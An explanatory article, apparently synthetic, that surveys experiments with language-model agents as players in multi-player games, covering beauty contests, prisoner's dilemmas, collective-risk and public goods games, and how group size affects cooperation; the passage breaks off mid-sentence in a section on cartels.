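# Strategic behaviour of language-model agents in multi-player competitive games

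## Games, players and language-model agents

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Since 2023, economists and computer scientists have used these models as players in games such as auctions, guessing contests and dilemmas over a common fund. Some want cheap substitutes for human subjects. Others expect models to buy, bargain and compete on people's behalf, and want to know beforehand how they will behave. Most early experiments had two players. In games with three or more, a player can help one rival against another, and choosing a good move requires guessing how the whole group will behave.

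### How a model becomes a player

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that manages the game. Before each move, the program sends the model a prompt containing the rules, a record of the game so far and a request for a move. The model retains nothing between calls, so the prompt is its only source of information about the current game. The program extracts the move from the model's reply, collects the other players' moves, calculates each player's payoff, updates the state of the game and writes the next prompt.

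Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, built every prompt from these parts. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose option J or option F. If both choose J, they get 3 points each, and if both choose F, they get 1 each. If one chooses J and the other chooses F, the first gets nothing and the second gets 5. In round seven of ten, the prompt also lists both players' choices in rounds one to six. Words like "cooperate" and "defect" might call up textbook answers from the model's training, so Affonso used neutral letters and changed them from trial to trial.

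Small design choices in the loop, such as how much history an agent sees, affect how it can play. Lu (2024), in *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests*, gave agents at most the last three rounds of a six-round game, to keep prompts short. An agent with that prompt cannot retaliate in round six for something that happened in round one. Mao, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *ALYMPICS*, carried the whole record forward throughout a twenty-day game. Models also answer with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, so researchers send the same prompt many times and study the spread of answers.

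A language-model agent can play against copies of the same model, which is called self-play, or against different models, which is called mixed play. It can also play against a simple program that follows a fixed rule, such as copying its opponent's last move. In some experiments, the opponent exists only as a description in the prompt.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A payoff is what a player receives from the game, such as points, money or survival. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, F is the best response to J (5 points rather than 3) and also to F (1 point rather than 0). J is therefore a dominated action, one that earns less than some alternative whatever the others do.

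A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players. Both players choosing F is an equilibrium, but it gives each of them 1 point when they could have had 3.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the others lose. The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game because the players share an interest in avoiding mutual defection, but each also has an interest in exploiting the other. Many games with several competitors also have mixed motives.

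Moves are simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the others' current choices. The program running the game may call ten models one after another, and their moves still count as simultaneous if no prompt contains another player's current move. Some games add a round of messages before the moves. Economists call these messages cheap talk if they don't directly affect payoffs and no rule enforces them, so a player may promise to choose J and then choose F.

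### Why a third player matters

The beauty contest is a simple game that shows the difference between having two players and having three. Every player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins a fixed prize, which players share if they tie. The name goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick.

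With two players, the lower number always wins. If they choose 20 and 60, the average is 40, two-thirds of that is about 27, and 20 is nearer. The average of two numbers is halfway between them, so two-thirds of the average is below halfway and therefore nearer to the lower number. Zero always wins or ties with another zero, so a player who sees this doesn't need to predict the rival's choice. Game theorists call such a choice weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better.

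When players try to guess two-thirds of the average, zero is a safe choice with two players but not with three. If the two rivals choose 30 and 60, a player who chooses zero brings the average to 30 and the target to 20, so the player at 30 wins. Choosing 20 would have won, because the target would have been about 24. But 20 loses if both rivals choose zero. The best choice therefore depends on what the rivals choose, which depends on what they expect.

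A third player also makes alliances possible, whereas two players competing for one prize have nobody to ally against. Suppose one player chooses 100 and a partner chooses 33. If their rival chooses 20, the target is 34, so the partner wins and the two can split the prize.

Zero is still the only equilibrium in the larger game, at least when players may choose any real number, but players need a chain of beliefs to reach it. The target can never exceed two-thirds of 100, so numbers above 66.7 are pointless. If everyone sees that, numbers above 44.4 are pointless too, and so on toward zero. Each step requires more confidence in other people's reasoning.

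This makes a high number hard to interpret. Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, point out that a player who chooses 25 in a group may have missed the equilibrium, or may have found it and doubted that the others would. The second explanation doesn't apply to the two-player game. Of 132 students who played the two-player version first, 13 chose zero. Grosskopf and Nagel concluded that most people start from some prominent number and adjust, and that doubts about others' rationality explain little of the behaviour in larger groups.

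### Levels of reasoning

Researchers still describe such adjustment using the levels of reasoning from Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). A level-0 player picks any number without thinking about the others, and these picks average 50. A level-1 player expects level-0 rivals and chooses two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 rivals and chooses about 22. A level-*k* player chooses 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which approaches zero as *k* rises. Nagel's subjects averaged 36.7 in their first round. Participants' suggested choices in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) had a similar average, 36.56.

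A second model, the cognitive hierarchy, drops the assumption that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than the player. Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, give an example in which a two-step player expects 40 percent of the others to choose at random and 60 percent to think one step. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and chooses about 27.

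Levels are a somewhat unreliable measure because they depend on the number from which steps are counted. GPT-4's most common choice in Lu's experiment was around 44, which is less than one step down from 50 but two steps down from 100. The same answers put Lu's models between levels 0 and 1 on average when steps are counted from the midpoint of the range, and between 1 and 2.5 when they are counted from the top.

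The ladder also describes a group of people better than a group of copies of one model. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of downloadable models, play the beauty contest. Each size settled on one or two numbers, whereas people's answers spread over several. The largest answered 44.44 at every temperature. Self-play with such a model is closer to one player facing itself than to a group of different players.

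In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models distinguish two-player games from games with many players. They described the opponents in a prompt, asked five models for a number, and repeated each request fifty times, without running a real game. The table compares the models' average choices with those of people in earlier experiments.

| Player | 2 players, students | 2 players, conference audience | 18 players, students | 18 players, conference audience |
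|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.57 | 21.73 | 29.31 | 18.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 21.70 | 13.88 | 20.56 | 15.34 |
| GPT-4o | 25.96 | 16.52 | 26.10 | 20.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.60 | 19.54 | 23.74 | 21.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.58 | 5.54 | 23.32 | 7.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.66 | 0.88 | 15.94 | 0.72 |

All five models chose lower numbers against conference audiences than against students. That is sensible with eighteen players, but with two the audience should not matter, because zero cannot lose to any opponent. Against students, going from two players to eighteen changed no model's average choice by more than three points, although it completely changed the logic of the game. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models failed to find the dominant strategy.

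The agent's guesses are harder to interpret because the prompt also told it that it had the same skills, knowledge and education as its opponents. A model that plays a first-year student convincingly should guess like one, and few first-year students choose zero. Still, the one explanation that Alekseenko and colleagues print for this two-player game, from GPT-4o mini, looks like a clear mistake. It reasons down from 50 to 33 to 22, as one might against a crowd, and doesn't mention that the lower number wins when there is only one rival.

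Models that reason at length before answering can do better. Kader and Lee compared groups of eleven with pairs and found that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of this type, played the two-player game almost as a fully rational player would. By contrast, the estimated reasoning depth of Claude 4 Sonnet in its thinking mode fell from 4.0 steps with eleven players to 2.3 with two.

Players who reason more deeply do not always win beauty contests. When people's guesses average in the thirties, a guess near zero usually loses. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), a set of tests based on records of human behaviour, the best models won only 17 percent of the beauty contests they played.

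### From two players to many

The experiments of 2023 mostly used matrix games, in which two players have two options each and the payoffs fit in a small table. According to Teo's summary of *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues found that a capable model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma well. It played poorly in the battle of the sexes, where both players gain by choosing the same option but disagree about which one they prefer.

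*ALYMPICS* was among the first studies to use more than two players. Mao and colleagues put five GPT-4 agents through a twenty-day drought with a daily auction for water. The agents earned between $70 and $120 a day and needed between 8 and 12 units of water each, 50 in all. In the harshest setting, only 10 to 20 units were for sale. Agents who got no water lost health, faster with each dry day, and could die. In that setting, the two poorest agents had a survival rate of 10 percent over ten games. In a second set of games, Mao and colleagues also gave the agents professions and personalities. Survival rose when water was scarcest and fell at the middle level of supply, but all five agents received different characters at once, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of each character.

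Lu's study, from the following year, put different models in the same game. Ten agents running on PaLM, a Google model, kept choosing about 50 for five rounds even though they saw every past result. When GPT-3.5 agents replaced some of them, the remaining PaLM agents began choosing lower numbers, and even one GPT-3.5 agent was enough to cause this. It is doubtful that the PaLM agents were reasoning, since some of them explained that they were copying the last winner. But the result was early evidence that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the other agents in the game.

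Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments*, built a benchmark of eight games, each played by ten copies of one model. In six of the games, players moved simultaneously for twenty rounds. In the other two, a shoot-out and a division of pirate gold, players moved in turn. GPT-3.5 opened the beauty contest at or near 50, as if the two-thirds rule did not apply, and then chose lower numbers as results came in. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall score of thirteen models, 69.8 out of 100. The beauty contest score measured closeness to zero, so a model earned credit for reaching the equilibrium with its own copies but not for anticipating or beating an opponent.

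These results are now out of date. Lu found that models reasoned less deeply than people in the beauty contest, but the newer models that Alekseenko and colleagues tested mostly guessed lower than people did. Affonso's comparison of 25 models in 38 games, published in April 2026, found that the models were fairly similar in strategic depth but differed greatly in cooperation, with rates ranging from 1.5 to 71.5 percent in the prisoner's dilemma.

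### Three conditions and three behaviours

Later experiments vary group size, the use of rank-dependent payoffs, and agents' personas. Group size is the number of players in one game, which determines how many rivals an agent has to predict and how much its own move affects the outcome. A rank-dependent payoff is based on a player's final rank, not the size of its score. In a winner-take-all game, for example, only first place earns anything. A persona is a description of character, role or attitude to risk in an agent's prompt, and it does not change the rules or payoffs.

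Researchers record three kinds of behaviour under these conditions: risk-taking, cooperation and deception. Risk-taking means choosing an option with more variable outcomes over a steadier one. Cooperation means accepting a loss, or giving up a gain, in a way that benefits other players. It becomes collusion when competitors cooperate in a way that harms someone outside the agreement, such as their customers. Deception means saying or doing something to make another player believe what the agent has reason to think is false.

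## Telling a strategic response from a fixed habit

An agent that pays its share of a common cost may have weighed the stakes, or it may do so in any game of that kind. Its behaviour is strategic if it changes when the incentives or the other players' behaviour change. A default is a choice that stays about the same even when the game changes so that another choice is best. The term refers only to the agent's behaviour, not to what the model computes. A default can look cooperative or aggressive. For example, an agent that always defects will seem shrewd until it plays with a partner who would have rewarded cooperation.

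Self-play often can't distinguish a strategic response from a fixed habit. Six copies of a model that calculates its fair share can produce the same games as six copies of a model that always picks the middle option.

### Three tests

Researchers can test whether agents are playing strategically by changing the payoffs and checking whether their choices change. The new payoffs have to affect which choice is best, or a strategic player has no reason to react. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests two kinds of payoff change in a prisoner's dilemma where agents learn how similar their opponent is to them. Multiplying every payoff by the same number had no real effect on the models' choices, which is sensible because the game is still the same. When cooperation brought the other player a larger benefit without requiring a larger sacrifice, the models began cooperating with less similar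 opponents.

The reverse test changes the story but keeps the payoffs, so a strategic player should play the same way. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a dilemma as sharing between friends, rather than as business, raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points. The estimate uses published cooperation rates for three models and four games rather than results from new games.

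In a second test, a researcher offers the agent a dominated action. No prediction about the other players can justify choosing it, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the agent expected.

In the third test, the agent plays with scripted partners, which are simple programs with fixed rules. Researchers know exactly how the partners will play, so they can compute the best response and compare the agent's moves with it.

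### A game with a threshold

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, applied all three tests to a collective-risk game, a type of game devised to study cooperation on climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others paid. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, one lottery for the whole group destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*. Players never get their payments back.

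Reaching the target costs the group 120 of its 240 units and leaves an average of 20 per player. A group that misses the target has wasted everything it paid, so the best way to miss is to pay nothing. Each player then keeps 40 units with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth 40(1 − *p*) on average. Reaching the target is therefore worthwhile only when

20 ≥ 40(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 1/2.

Players expect 20 units if they reach the target, whether the risk is 90 percent or 10 percent. If they pay nothing, they expect 4 units at a risk of 90 percent and 36 at 10 percent.

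The same threshold applies to self-interested players. Suppose contributions will total exactly 120 units, including *x* from one player. Contributing leaves that player with 40 − *x*. Contributing nothing makes the group miss the target and leaves the player with an expected 40(1 − *p*), so contributing is worthwhile only if *x* is at most 40*p*. Six contributions of that size can reach 120 only if *p* is at least one half. Everyone contributing nothing is also an equilibrium whenever *p* is below 1, because one player can add at most 40 units and can't reach the target alone.

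Paying is a dominated action in two cases in this game, because it only makes the payer poorer. The first is when the risk is zero. The second is when the risk is anything short of certain and the pool has either reached 120 or fallen too far behind to reach it.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and xAI's Grok 4.20. They used versions of the last two that don't reason at length before answering. In the prompt, they called the pool a "climate account" and wrote that the group "must" reach the target. They mentioned the equal split, 2 units per player per round, twice, but never stated what the player should try to achieve.

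### Paying at any risk, including none

In self-play, four of the five models paid close to 20 units per player at every positive risk. The left half of the table gives their average payments with the original prompt. For the right half, Huynh and colleagues replaced the loaded words with neutral ones and told each agent that only its own final cash mattered.

| Average units paid per player | No risk | 10% risk | 90% risk | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
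|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

People who played by the same rules in the original experiment did respond to risk. Half of the human groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent.

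Risk aversion could explain some of the flat payments. A risk-averse player may prefer a certain 20 units to a 90 percent chance of 40. But four models still paid when there was no risk and the choice was between a certain 20 and a certain 40. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk. With the original prompt, its payments differed between no risk and some risk, but not between a small risk and a large one.

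The stated goal had a large effect at zero risk. Neutral wording alone changed little, with Claude Haiku 4.5 still paying 18.0 units and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 19.9. Both paid almost nothing once the prompt said that only the agent's own cash mattered, but they returned to the fair share at a 10 percent risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Its low-risk payment of 7.7 units was wasted, since none of those ten groups reached the target.

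Success rates alone would have hidden most of this behaviour. With the original prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 each reached the target in all 110 self-play games. Gemini players kept 20 units on average and Grok players kept 5, because Grok groups typically filled the pool by about round seven and then continued contributing. Qwen3-235B players contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, and then 95 percent of them contributed nothing in the tenth. Their groups reached the target in two of 110 games, but every group would have reached it if each player had repeated its ninth-round contribution.

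### Right answers and unchanged play

The models may not have understood the game, so Huynh and colleagues checked by interrupting 150 games with questions. They asked these in separate calls so that the answers could not influence play. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly. This is a weak test because the prompt contained the answers, and an earlier audit of a game about an AI development race found that models can recall rules correctly and still calculate payoffs badly.

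In a harder question, the models had to say which of two plans gives more cash on average: paying 2 units every round and reaching the target, or paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly all 90 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 percent. In rounds one and five at a 10 percent risk, these three models answered that paying nothing was worth more 97 percent of the time. Yet the players that gave those answers paid an average of 20.1 units in the same games, almost the same as the 20.3 they paid at a 90 percent risk, where the correct answer is the opposite.

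Qwen3-235B said at every risk that paying nothing was better, and paid 18 units anyway.

So the first three models could rank the two plans but didn't act on the ranking. This doesn't show that they knew their best move and ignored it, because the question fixes what the group does in each plan, whereas a real player has to guess. A very cautious player could also agree that paying nothing is worth more on average and still prefer the certain 20. Huynh and colleagues didn't ask the question at zero risk, where caution couldn't explain the models' choices.

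### Beside scripted partners

In another 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. In some games the partners always paid 0, so the pool couldn't exceed 40 and the model's best response was to pay nothing. In others they always paid 4, which filled the pool without the model's help, so paying nothing was again best. Partners who always paid 2 contributed 100 units between them, leaving the model to supply the last 20. Its best response was then to pay nothing if the risk was below one half and exactly 20 if it was above. A fourth type of partner copied the group's average, which in practice meant paying 2 every round. Huynh and colleagues confirmed these best responses by trying all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves.

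Every model paid something in all 1,000 games. In 186 games a model's play was exactly optimal, and in all of them the best total was 20, which most of the models tended to pay anyway.

An agent that doesn't know its partners are scripted may have good reason to pay for a few rounds while it learns how they behave. That reason no longer applies once the outcome is certain, usually from round seven on. GPT-5.6 Luna made no payments after that point, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made very few. Qwen3-235B paid another 12.1 units per game after its group had certainly failed and 8.1 after it had certainly succeeded, while Grok 4.20 paid 11.1 and 16.2 respectively. The prompt didn't display the running total, so some of these payments may be due to arithmetic errors, but the other three models had to work out the total from the same record and mostly stopped in time.

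The models did respond to their partners. For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in what it contributed, while the level of risk explained at most 5 percent, even counting its interaction with partner type. Risk would have explained half the variation for a player that always gave the best response. Not all the reactions were sensible. Qwen3-235B contributed 29.9 units when its partners contributed nothing, and every unit was wasted. It contributed 18.1 when its partners contributed their share, and usually missed the target by a single contribution of 2. Grok 4.20 opened with 4 in about half its games and with 2 in the rest, and then mostly repeated its opening move.

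An agent may respond poorly to a scripted opponent because it fails to predict what the opponent will do, or because it predicts correctly and still chooses badly. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separated these causes in a two-player game of hide-and-seek, in which the seeker wins by matching the opponent's choice and the hider by avoiding it. The opponents were algorithms whose beliefs the researchers knew. When GPT-5.4 was given those beliefs, it chose the best action in 96.3 percent of decisions, up from 66.7 percent. Asking it to write down its own estimate of the beliefs didn't reliably improve its predictions. The test covered only 54 decisions per condition, but it suggests that the model found it harder to infer an opponent's beliefs than to act on them.

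Good results against one scripted opponent are weak evidence that a model responds strategically. A model trained by Xie and colleagues averaged 38 points out of a possible 50 as seeker against a script that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but it lost 8.6 points on average against GPT-5.4.

Researchers can also miss real adaptation. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a program that learns its opponent's habits played matches of 2,000 hands. Against an opponent that always bet in a simplified form of poker, the program's average reward rose from 0.14 in the first hundred hands to 0.34 in the rest. A measure that split each match into two parts showed almost no change in 18 of 20 combinations of game and opponent, partly because the program learned so early. Huynh and colleagues avoid this problem by recording payments in each round.

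### Could an equal split be sensible?

An agent can have good reasons to contribute 2 units a round. When the risk is above one half, many divisions of the 120 units are equilibria, and players who can't talk need a way to settle on one. An equal split is the obvious candidate. Game theorists call this a focal point, a solution people choose because they expect others to choose it too. An agent might also contribute out of concern for the group.

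Concern for the group can't explain payments at zero risk, since nobody receives the money. At a 10 percent risk, the group as a whole expects to keep more by paying nothing, so concern for the group can explain payments only if the agent also dislikes risk.

The focal-point explanation fits the evidence better. The prompt mentions an equal split twice, which might have suggested it to the models, and *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) cites evidence that suggestions can sway agents much more than they sway people. Yet when Huynh and colleagues deleted both mentions, no model paid significantly less. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still split the target exactly in 97 percent of cases, which requires only dividing 120 by sixty payments. Qwen3-235B's average rose from 18.4 to 34.8 units and Grok 4.20's reached the maximum of 40, so the mentions had apparently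 been holding those two models' payments down. At zero risk, however, players have nothing to coordinate on, so a focal point isn't useful.

A simpler explanation for the zero-risk payments is that the agents misread the assignment. The original prompt names a group target and no personal goal, so an agent could reasonably assume that its job was to reach the target. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid far less once the prompt stated a goal, which fits this explanation well. Grok 4.20 still paid 36.7 units, which doesn't fit. Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording of the goal and never told agents to maximise the group's earnings, so their results can't show whether payments fell because the goal was clear or because it was selfish.

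Once they had a goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made flat payments across positive risk levels. None of these explanations accounts for that, though strong risk aversion still might. Their behaviour with scripted partners suggests that they follow a rule such as "pay the fair share while the target is open". Under such a rule, a model pays if the target can still be reached, whether or not it is worth reaching.

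### Mixed tables

A habit that works when a model plays with copies of itself can fail when it plays with other models. Huynh and colleagues mixed every pair of models in every proportion across 1,500 games. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target. When a Qwen3-235B player replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because the five Gemini players contributed exactly their shares, which left no margin when the Qwen player skipped the last round. Groups of five Claude Haiku 4.5 players and one Qwen player succeeded in all 30 games, because Haiku players tend to contribute slightly more than their share.

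Mixed tables also showed adaptation that self-play had hidden. GPT-5.6 Luna paid 10.5 units beside five Grok 4.20 players, who overpay, compared with 19.1 beside five players of any other model. Most of that reduction came before the pool reached its target of 120, so GPT-5.6 Luna was not simply stopping once the target was met. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also paid less beside the Grok 4.20 players, but mainly because they stopped once the pool reached the target.

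Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to simulate which model would spread if users kept switching to whatever earned more. Agents in the simulation tend to copy higher earners, and occasionally a new model enters and either takes over or dies out. The result depended on population size.

When the whole population is a single group of six, Qwen3-235B does best at all three simulated risk levels (10, 50 and 90 percent). Everyone in the group shares the same pool and the same lottery, so whoever pays least earns most, even if that player has just made the group miss the target. At a 90 percent risk, the selected populations reach the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent if one of the five models were picked at random.

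With 30 agents who meet at randomly drawn tables, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite takes over almost completely at risks of 50 and 90 percent. An agent that makes its own table miss the target now also competes with agents at other tables, who are unaffected. At a 90 percent risk, six Qwen players together have an expected payoff of about 2 units each, compared with 20 for six Gemini players. The switch from Qwen to Gemini happens with as few as seven or eight agents. At a 10 percent risk, where missing the target matters little, Qwen wins in both populations.

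These rankings could easily change. If Qwen3-235B is not among the candidates, GPT-5.6 Luna wins the single table. Qwen's advantage comes from skipping the last payment, and the share of its players that did so ranged from 41 to 100 percent depending on the prompt's wording.

### Fixed depth and fixed dispositions

The habit may be a fixed depth of reasoning. Teo, who studied the Qwen 2.5 family, argues that these models are static level-*k* players. On this account, training attaches a depth of reasoning to a type of game, and the model keeps to that depth as the game unfolds.

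The evidence comes mainly from a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token put in the common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the giver loses 0.6 tokens and the group gains. People start by giving about half their tokens and then give less, by 0.91 tokens a round in the data Teo used. The models' contributions rose slightly over the rounds, on average, at all six model sizes. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, responded to the type of game, giving 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But when the prompt pointed out the final round, the model still gave its usual amount in all but one case, even though giving then could not lead other players to give more later.

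A steady contribution doesn't prove a fixed habit. When Teo told the largest model what the others would give on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from them, much as people do. Identical players with such a rule could settle at a level and stay there. The lack of a last-round drop is better evidence for Teo's account. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also suggests that the models are missing something, because a simple program that bases its contributions on other players' reproduced the human decline, while ten of eleven language models did not.

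Teo tested one family of fairly small, older models. Affonso's much broader study compared 25 models in 38 games, and some of them reacted to the last round. Affonso found that the models differed little from one another in competitive and coordination games, with a competitiveness index ranging only from 0.28 to 0.38 and a rate of successful coordination from 0.62 to 0.85. This similarity doesn't in itself show strategic skill, since the models could share a habit or a mistake. The models differed widely in how much they cooperated, and these differences are more informative because Affonso also recorded how each model replied to its opponent's previous move.

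Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent defected. This is close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1 percent of the time after cooperation and 1.0 percent after defection, so it hardly reacted to its opponent's moves. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2 percent) than after cooperation (14.3 percent), which leaves it open to exploitation.

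GPT-5 Nano's constant defection can score poorly over ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, though it looks rational because defecting is the best move in a single round. With Affonso's payoffs, a player who always defects against tit-for-tat earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. Always cooperating earns 30, and the best response, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last, earns 32.

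Gemini 3 Pro's results resemble that plan. Across the ten-round cooperation games, it cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 percent of final rounds, when its opponent could no longer reciprocate. By the dominated-action test, Claude had a habit of cooperating even after it stopped being useful, although it also responded most faithfully to its opponents' moves. Affonso suggests that Claude's training made cooperation a goal in itself, but notes that the model may not have reasoned back from the end of the game.

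The habits also change between versions of a model. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent in Gemini 3 Flash. Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable. The nine largest models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination of game and opponent, while the other sixteen also played against one another. Part of any gap between the two groups may therefore come from their different opponents.

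## How the number of players affects cooperation and collusion

Researchers can also look for strategic behaviour by comparing groups of different sizes, since adding players changes the payoff from each choice. But the comparison is hard to interpret because adding a player changes several things at once.

### What another player changes

When a group splits the benefit of a shared project equally, each contributor gets back a smaller share as the group gets larger.

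A player in a larger group is also less likely to decide the outcome. If a project needs contributions from half the group and every other player tosses a coin to decide whether to contribute, one player's contribution determines whether the project succeeds 38 percent of the time in a group of four, but only 10 percent of the time in a group of 64. When only first place earns a reward, a larger field also lowers each player's chance of winning, which can make taking risks more attractive.

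Defectors become harder to spot and to punish as the number of players grows. A seller that loses customers can usually guess who took them if it has one rival, but not if it has four, unless prices are public. Punishment is less precise too, because a price war against one cheat also hurts the three sellers who kept their prices up.

For a language model, more players also mean a longer prompt. A prompt that lists everyone's last 100 moves contains 200 moves with two players and 500 with five, and the model may overlook or misread some of them. If cooperation falls as the group grows, the agents may be responding to weaker incentives to cooperate or losing track of the other players' moves.

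### Public goods

In a public goods game like Teo's, the program multiplies the common pot and divides it equally, so each player's payoff is

money kept + (multiplier × total contributions) / N.

In a public goods game with N players, a player gets back the multiplier divided by N for each unit they contribute. With a multiplier of 2, that is 0.5 with four players and 0.2 with ten. Whenever the return is below 1, a player earns more in a single round by keeping the unit, whatever the others do, even though everyone gains if everyone contributes.

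A researcher who enlarges the group can hold either the multiplier or the individual return fixed, but not both.

| Per unit contributed | 4 players, multiplier 2 | 10 players, multiplier 2 | 10 players, multiplier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the giver | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Giver's net loss | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total gain to the others | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Contributors needed for each to break even | 2 | 5 | 2 |

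Neither comparison isolates group size, because the effects of giving also change. Givers lose more in the larger group if the multiplier is fixed, whereas with a fixed return they lose the same amount but do three times as much good.

The classic human experiment, by Isaac and Walker in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (1988), used groups of four and ten with individual returns of 0.3 and 0.75. People gave less when the return was lower. At a return of 0.3, groups of ten gave more than groups of four, and at 0.75 size made little difference. With the multiplier fixed at 3 (four players at 0.75 or ten at 0.3), the larger group gave less, which reflected the smaller return rather than group size itself.

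Language models can respond to the return too. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) kept groups at three players and used multipliers of 1.1, 2.0 and 2.9, for individual returns of about 0.37, 0.67 and 0.97. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Mistral Large all cooperated more as the multiplier rose, in both English and Vietnamese, and cooperation declined over the ten rounds. If models like these contribute less in a larger group with the same multiplier, the lower individual return may fully explain it. Other models may not respond to the return at all, since Huynh and colleagues' paper on the collective-risk game cites a study in which contributions could stay the same even when the public good returned nothing.

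Differences between models can be larger than any effect group size is likely to have. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. Before contributing, each agent chose between two institutions with separate pots. In one, members could spend further tokens to reward or punish each other.

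Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens a round, about the same as the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the study was based on. The other three conventional models gave between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave 5.4, and 69 percent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. It is less clear whether its successor, o3-mini, was free-riding. At low and medium reasoning effort, it gave about 9 and 11 tokens round after round, which looks more like a habit.

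Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone doesn't bring cooperation. Some of the cooperation may come from a mistake, as suggested by one explanation in which Llama describes contributing everything as a way to maximise the project's earnings and therefore its own payoff. But if all seven agents share a pot, a token returns only 0.23 to its giver, so contributing raises Llama's payoff only if it brings in rewards or changes what others do. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were each run only once.

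N is also hard to define in this study, because the agents chose which institution to join and so determined their own group size. Each institution divides its pot among its own members, so a token returns 0.23 in an institution of seven but 0.8 in an institution of two. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not vary the total number of agents in their main experiment, so it can't show whether o1-mini would free-ride less in a smaller group.

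### When a cartel holds together

Sellers who collude on a high price face a similar dilemma. Suppose *N* equal firms sell the same good, and buyers always choose the cheapest seller. At the agreed price, the firms together earn a profit of 1 per period, so each earns 1/*N*. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole market and earns almost 1 for one period. From then on, its rivals charge no more than cost, and nobody makes a profit.

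Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next period's profit compared with this period's. Keeping the agreed price is worth

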